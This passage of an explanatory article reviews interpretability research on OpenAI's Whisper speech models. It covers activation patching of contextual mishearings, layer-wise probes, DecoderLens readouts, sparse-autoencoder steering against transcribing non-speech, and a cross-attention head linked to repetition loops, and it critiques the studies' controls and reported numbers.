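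The comparison with Qwen2-Audio suggests that the contextual error arises in the decoder. Glazer and colleagues describe Qwen2-Audio's encoder as that of Whisper large-v3, kept frozen. If so, both decoders received the same encoder output, yet in at least 98 sentences Qwen2-Audio's decoder made the contextual error and Whisper's did not. In those sentences, the encoder had preserved enough of the sound for a decoder to get the word right.

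### How many patches it took

A sentence counts as restored if any patch works, so the success rate depends on how many patches the researchers tried. In large-v3, the encoder has 64 attention and feed-forward blocks and 640 attention heads, and the decoder has 96 blocks and 1,280 heads. Glazer and colleagues write that they patched all the subcomponents, but they do not report how many patches each sentence received or how many values of α they used.

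Suppose that each of the 64 encoder blocks had an independent 3% chance of tipping a close decision towards the spoken word. The chance that at least one would succeed is

$$1 - 0.97^{64} \approx 0.86$$

The reported success rate per sentence for the encoder is 85.0%. If every head was also patched separately, a 0.3% chance of success per patch would give a rate of 88%. Real patches are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how the success rate per sentence can be high even when individual patches almost never work.

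Glazer and colleagues report no control for how much of the result comes from trying many patches. One such control would be to play "white rice", which Whisper presumably gets right, and apply the same patches. If they turned "rice" into "lice" about as often, noise would simply be changing close decisions. Another would be to choose the best component on half of the 153 sentences and test it on the other half. They also don't report how often Whisper mishears the same synthetic words in neutral sentences, so some of the 153 errors may be ordinary mishearings unrelated to context.

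The published experiment shows that intervening on the encoder can undo a contextual error, but not that the encoder caused it. Replacing the noise with speech would make the test more specific. One could insert the same audio of "lice" into "the nurse combed out white lice", then copy the encoder vectors for that word into the run on "we had chicken with white lice", keeping the prefix fixed. If "lice" became more likely, the original vectors must have carried information from the rest of the sentence that favoured "rice".

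### Phones, words and meanings by layer

Even if patching can't locate the bias, the encoder might hold the kind of information that could produce one. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, measured how closely the vectors in each encoder layer match various properties of phones and words. Her main tool, canonical correlation analysis, takes a set of vectors x and a set of descriptions y and finds the weights that make their combinations correlate as strongly as possible:

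$$\rho = \max_{v,\,w}\ \mathrm{corr}\left(v^{\top}x,\ w^{\top}y\right)$$

It then repeats this for further pairs of weights, and the final score is a weighted average of the correlations. To avoid overfitting, Pasad computed the score on examples she had not used to find the weights.

In Whisper's encoder, the match with phone identity peaked in an intermediate layer and then fell slightly, while the match with word identity kept rising to the last layer. Pasad suggests that word information is more useful for predicting word pieces, which Whisper has to do. In all the models she analysed, the vectors from the middle of a word identified it about as well as the average over the whole word. So the later layers represent more than individual speech sounds, but the information about a word stays close to the time the speaker says it.

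Syntax and meaning also matched well in the deepest layers, but this does not show that the encoder analyses sentences, because Pasad's description of a word is the same wherever the word occurs. For syntax, it records how often the word appears as each part of speech in a collection of annotated text. "Light" gets 0.52 for noun and 0.41 for adjective, even in a sentence where it is clearly a noun. An encoder that only recognised the word "light" could therefore match this description well. The descriptions of meaning have the same limitation, since "family" always gets 0.96 for group and 0.04 for act.

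She also tested sentence-level meaning by averaging the encoder vectors of each sentence, comparing pairs of sentences, and checking the resulting similarities against human judgments. Counting the words that two transcripts share gives a correlation of 0.40, and the best model in her study reached 0.64. Whisper did no better than models trained on speech without any text. Pasad suggests that Whisper's decoder may handle more of the meaning, or that averaging may discard what the encoder represents.

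### Does the encoder group words by meaning?

Glazer and colleagues used linear probes to test whether the encoder represents word meaning. They synthesised 50 spoken words in each of several categories, such as fruits, tools and countries, and averaged the encoder's vectors over time to get one vector per recording. They then trained a classifier to distinguish each pair of categories. Accuracy rose through the upper layers and averaged 85.6% over 66 pairs in the last layer, compared with 50% for guessing.

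The reported details of this experiment are inconsistent. The appendix lists 11 categories, which make 55 pairs, but it mentions 47. It also gives the vector width as 768, which is the width for Whisper small, while large-v3 uses 1,280. Accuracy for distinguishing countries from clothing is 96.7% in the main text and 100% in the appendix. The overall result may well still hold, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

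Word identity alone probably can't explain the result. If each word occurs once in the data, as the description suggests, the test words are new to the probe, so it can't have memorised their categories and must use something that the words in a category share.

Words in the same category may share sounds rather than meaning. Many country names end in "-ia" or "-land", many professions end in "-er" or "-ist", and names of body parts are often one syllable long. Word length could also affect the vectors, because they are averages over the recording. Countries were the easiest category, with an average accuracy of 91.2%, which fits this explanation. Academic subjects fit it less well, reaching only 73.0% even though many of them end in "-ology" or "-ics".

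Accuracy may rise across layers only because later layers make the form of a word easier to read out. Running the same probe on the spectrogram, or on invented words with typical endings, would show how much of the accuracy comes from sound. Because the recordings contained isolated words, even perfect accuracy would still not show that the encoder uses "chicken" to interpret "lice".

*The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* comes closer to testing the effect of context, because it compares the same word across phrases. It trains a probe on Whisper small to distinguish the preposition "up" from other words, then applies the probe to phrases such as "pick up". A lower probe score means that the vector for "up" looks less like the ordinary preposition. If a model stores common phrases as units, the score should be lower when the verb makes "up" predictable.

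In the decoder, the score clearly fell as predictability rose (correlation −0.19), and the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the phrase's frequency and the duration of "up". In the encoder, the correlation was −0.02, and the 95% interval for the corresponding effect just included zero. The encoder effect became clearer when they also trained the probe on words that contain the sound, such as "couple", but was still less than a fifth of the size of the decoder's.

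The encoder and decoder therefore show the same tendency, but it is far weaker in the encoder. Even this small effect could be partly acoustic, because people may pronounce a predictable "up" differently in ways other than its length, and the encoder would register that.

### Reading early layers through the decoder

A probe needs training, and whoever designs it has to decide what to look for. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, let Whisper's own decoder read the intermediate encoder layers instead. They stop the encoder after layer i, apply the normalisation that usually follows the last layer, and give the result to the decoder:

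$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(x, i) = \mathrm{Dec}\left(f(\mathrm{Enc}(x)_i)\right)$$

The experiment used Whisper base, small and medium, with 100 sentences in each of nine languages. In one English example, the speaker talks about turning off gadgets that are "not in use". With the first seven layers of Whisper medium's encoder, the decoder produced no text. At layers 9 and 11 it produced "tornado", and at layer 14 "tony i am glad you are here". At layer 15 nearly the whole sentence appeared, with "not news" in place of "not in use". This became "not used" at layer 20 and "not in use" at layer 21. Most of the recordings showed a similar progression.

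Glazer and colleagues applied the same technique, which they call Encoder Lens, to 400 recordings with large-v3. Up to about encoder layer 22 of 32, the decoder mostly produced nothing or punctuation. Between layers 20 and 27, it sometimes produced a fluent sentence that began like the recording and then diverged from it. For instance, "Yes, I need repose" became "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27, the output tended to loop, and only the last two layers gave correct transcripts.

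The fluent sentences more likely come from the decoder than from the encoder. An intermediate layer gives the decoder a little usable information about the audio, perhaps enough for the first word, and the decoder continues with common phrases, much as it does when Whisper transcribes noise. Langedijk and colleagues found something similar in a small model that solves logic puzzles. Even when they fed its decoder random noise, the decoder produced variables and truth values in the correct format.

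An early layer may contain information even when the decoder outputs nothing from it, because the same feature may take a form there that the decoder never learned to read. Langedijk and colleagues raise this concern themselves, and other results support it. In large-v3, probes can already separate some categories of words at layers 18 to 21, where the decoder usually outputs nothing. The output also becomes readable at layer 15 of 24 in the medium example, but only at layer 31 of 32 in large-v3. The larger model seems unlikely to recognise words only at the very end.

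The late corrections are more informative. Changing "not news" to "not in use" requires choosing between phrases that sound alike, and something in the encoder's upper layers determined the choice. Those layers may have processed the sound in finer detail, or they may have used the fact that gadgets are often in use and rarely news.

The translation results are similarly ambiguous. The token that selects translation goes only into the decoder's prefix, so the encoder processes a recording identically for both tasks. Yet the decoder needed later encoder layers to translate a recording than to transcribe it. The upper layers must therefore add something that helps translation more. This could be information about meaning, but translation may simply be more sensitive to poor input.

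Glazer and colleagues also examined the decoder's layers by applying its final scoring step to the output of earlier layers. The probability of the token that Whisper eventually wrote stayed low until about layer 20, then rose steeply. From about layer 25, the leading alternatives sounded more like the chosen token. The last decoder layers thus seem to choose among similar-sounding words, as one would expect if the encoder's output had not settled the choice between "rice" and "lice".

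### Information that is present but may not be used

None of these readouts shows whether Whisper uses the information a probe finds. At encoder layer 25 of large-v3, for example, a probe identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy, although English transcripts seldom depend on gender. Similarly, the French homophone study found that grammatical number was detectable in the encoder but that the decoder apparently made little use of it.

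Glazer and colleagues collected 400 recordings of speech and 400 without speech, the latter mainly sounds that Whisper had transcribed as words. A probe on the last token's vector told the two groups apart with 100% accuracy from layer 10 to layer 28 of the decoder. The distinction is therefore available inside the decoder even when Whisper outputs words for recordings without speech.

The probe may be recognising invented text rather than the absence of speech, which would be an easier task. By the last token, the decoder's input includes the transcript it has generated, and a stock phrase such as "thank you" is quite different from a sentence in an audiobook. If the probe relies on this difference, the information would become available too late to prevent the error.

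Changing the information is a better test of whether it matters. Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, first trained a classifier to predict from the encoder's features which non-speech clips Whisper would treat as speech. They then pushed the features that mattered most in the opposite direction:

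$$z' = z + \alpha\, s \odot \bar{Z}$$

Here z holds the features at one encoder position and Z̄ holds their average values. The vector s is −1 for selected features associated with hallucination, +1 for selected features associated with its absence, and 0 for all others. The autoencoder turns z′ back into an encoder vector, and the model continues from that vector. Changing 25 features was enough for Whisper small, and 10 per layer was enough for large-v3.

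| Model | Non-speech clips treated as speech | English word errors, easier set | English word errors, harder set | Chinese character errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, unchanged | 72.63% | 3.50% | 10.28% | 21.96% |
| Small, layer 12 steered | 14.11% | 4.45% | 11.34% | 79.01% |
| Large-v3, unchanged | 86.88% | 2.11% | 4.02% | 9.29% |
| Large-v3, layer 32 steered | 29.03% | 2.38% | 4.87% | 42.87% |
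| Large-v3, layers 26 and 32 steered | 27.33% | 3.70% | 7.58% | 59.92% |

The effect on noise is large. English transcription remains mostly intact, but Chinese transcription does not, partly because the autoencoders were trained without Chinese speech. Aparin and colleagues conclude that hallucination is not only a decoder problem, since the encoder's vectors already reflect it.

That is true in the sense that something in those vectors affects whether Whisper treats a clip as speech. But the decoder gets all its information about the sound from the encoder, so a suitable change to the encoder output could suppress almost any behavior, wherever it originates. Calm-Whisper achieved a comparable reduction by retraining a few decoder heads, so this error, like "white lice", can be fixed in either the encoder or the decoder.

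The measure is also limited because it depends on Whisper's confidence. A clip counts as a hallucination if Whisper's estimated probability of no speech is below 0.6 or its average log-probability for the text is above −1, the thresholds that Whisper's software uses to discard output. Steering may therefore have changed the model's confidence more than the words it wrote, which is useful in practice but is weaker evidence of how the words arise.

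Interventions did link one kind of error to a specific part of the model. Whisper sometimes gets stuck repeating a phrase, and Glazer and colleagues collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to cause this. They replaced the output of one decoder component at a time with its output for a clean recording, or set it to zero. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases, and layer 18 accounted for another 13%. Within layer 18, changing head 13 alone reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changing self-attention or the feed-forward networks had no measurable effect.

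Head 13 was the best of 640 cross-attention heads, and the researchers seem to have chosen and tested it on the same recordings, so its effect on new recordings may be smaller. Selection is less likely to explain the contrast between types of component, because the search covered all 32 layers for each type. These results suggest that repetition depends on how the decoder takes in the audio. Self-attention, which reads the text already written, might have seemed a more likely source, since language models can get stuck on their own output. Several self-attention layers could still share a role that doesn't show up in any single layer.
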